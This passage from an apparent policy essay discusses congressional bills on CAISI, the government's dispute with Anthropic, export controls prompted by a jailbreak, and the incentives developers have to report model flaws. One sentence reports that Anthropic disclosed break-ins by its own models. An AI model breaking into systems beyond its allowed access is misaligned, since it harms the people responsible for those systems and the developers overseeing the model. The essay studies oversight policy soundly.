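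The committee agreed more easily that the centre should exist than on how large it should be. Jay Obernolte, a Republican member, acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much money CAISI needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also proposed removing a limit on how many technical experts it could hire, then withdrew the amendment because the right number was unclear. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, wanted more money than his colleagues' amendments would have authorised (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*).

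In the Senate, Young, Cantwell and colleagues (2026) introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February, with two sponsors from each party. The bill, which would also establish CAISI in law, went to the Commerce Committee. The committee approved a version in 2024, according to MeriTalk, but committee approval does not guarantee that a bill will become law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a broader House draft (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), also has a section on the centre. None of these bills appears to have become law.

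A law would make CAISI harder to abolish and give Congress a firmer basis for funding and questioning it, but it would not automatically make the centre independent. The House bill would keep CAISI under the commerce secretary, and a commerce secretary invited White House officials to help run it. An earlier draft, also from the House Science Committee (2026), called for a study of whether CAISI should become a separate agency within the Commerce Department, but the commerce secretary would still be in charge of that agency.

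More specific rules would protect CAISI better. Congress could give the director a fixed term and require CAISI to send its full findings to certain committees and publish a summary of each evaluation unless it gives a reason not to. A president could still appoint a loyal director, but would find it harder to remove a director after four days or to stop publication with a private instruction.

### Speaking frankly to a government that can punish

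Companies tell CAISI about their models partly because they expect it to use the information to help fix problems. In 2026 Anthropic learned that other parts of the government could seriously harm it.

In February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic remove its limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The company refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The president also directed federal agencies to stop using Claude, but a judge temporarily blocked the directive in March, according to Legis1.

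Two courts later reached different conclusions about the designations, which rested on different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

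The dispute began over how the military could use Claude, not over anything Anthropic had told a testing agency. It therefore shows that refusing the government can harm a developer, but offers little direct evidence about the consequences of being open with it. The appeals court's reasoning is more likely to discourage openness, because the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A developer that can correct a model after delivery would normally want safety officials to know, but may now hesitate to tell them.

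On 12 June, ten days after Trump's order had ruled out compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it had to shut down both models for everyone within hours. According to a letter of 3 August signed by five Democrats (U.S. Senate, 2026), the government did not disclose its concern at first and later described it as a narrow jailbreak. The government lifted the last controls on 30 June.

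CAISI, whose staff look for jailbreaks, is part of the same department. A company that helps CAISI find a jailbreak is therefore giving information to a department that can take its product off the market. Airlines have more protection because they give their safety data to MITRE, which cannot ground aircraft. Companies can also cause trouble for one another. Axios reported that Amazon had raised concerns about Anthropic's safety with Bessent, but did not say whether this led to the controls.

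Anthropic kept sharing information. It disclosed break-ins by its own models in July, accepted outside testing and published its training-loss figures in December, and signed the White House accord. But these were mostly public acts, which can improve a company's reputation or put pressure on its rivals. Fear would be more likely to affect private conversations, which outsiders cannot observe. For example, an engineer might decide not to tell a government tester about a weakness the engineer only partly understands.

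An unpredictable penalty could deter a company from reporting a safety problem even when the government would probably just help. Suppose a model earns $50 million a day. Its developer finds a jailbreak and expects CAISI's help in fixing it to be worth $10 million. But there is a one-in-fifty chance that the government would respond to the report by suspending the model for 18 days, which would cost $900 million. The expected loss from a suspension is $18 million, more than the help is worth, so the company doesn't report the jailbreak.

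The five senators asked the administration to explain its standards for such restrictions and what notice and appeal rights companies would have. In the example, a published rule limiting suspensions to three days for flaws the developer was already fixing would cut the expected loss to $3 million. The company would then report the jailbreak, and the government could still impose a longer suspension on a developer that hid one.
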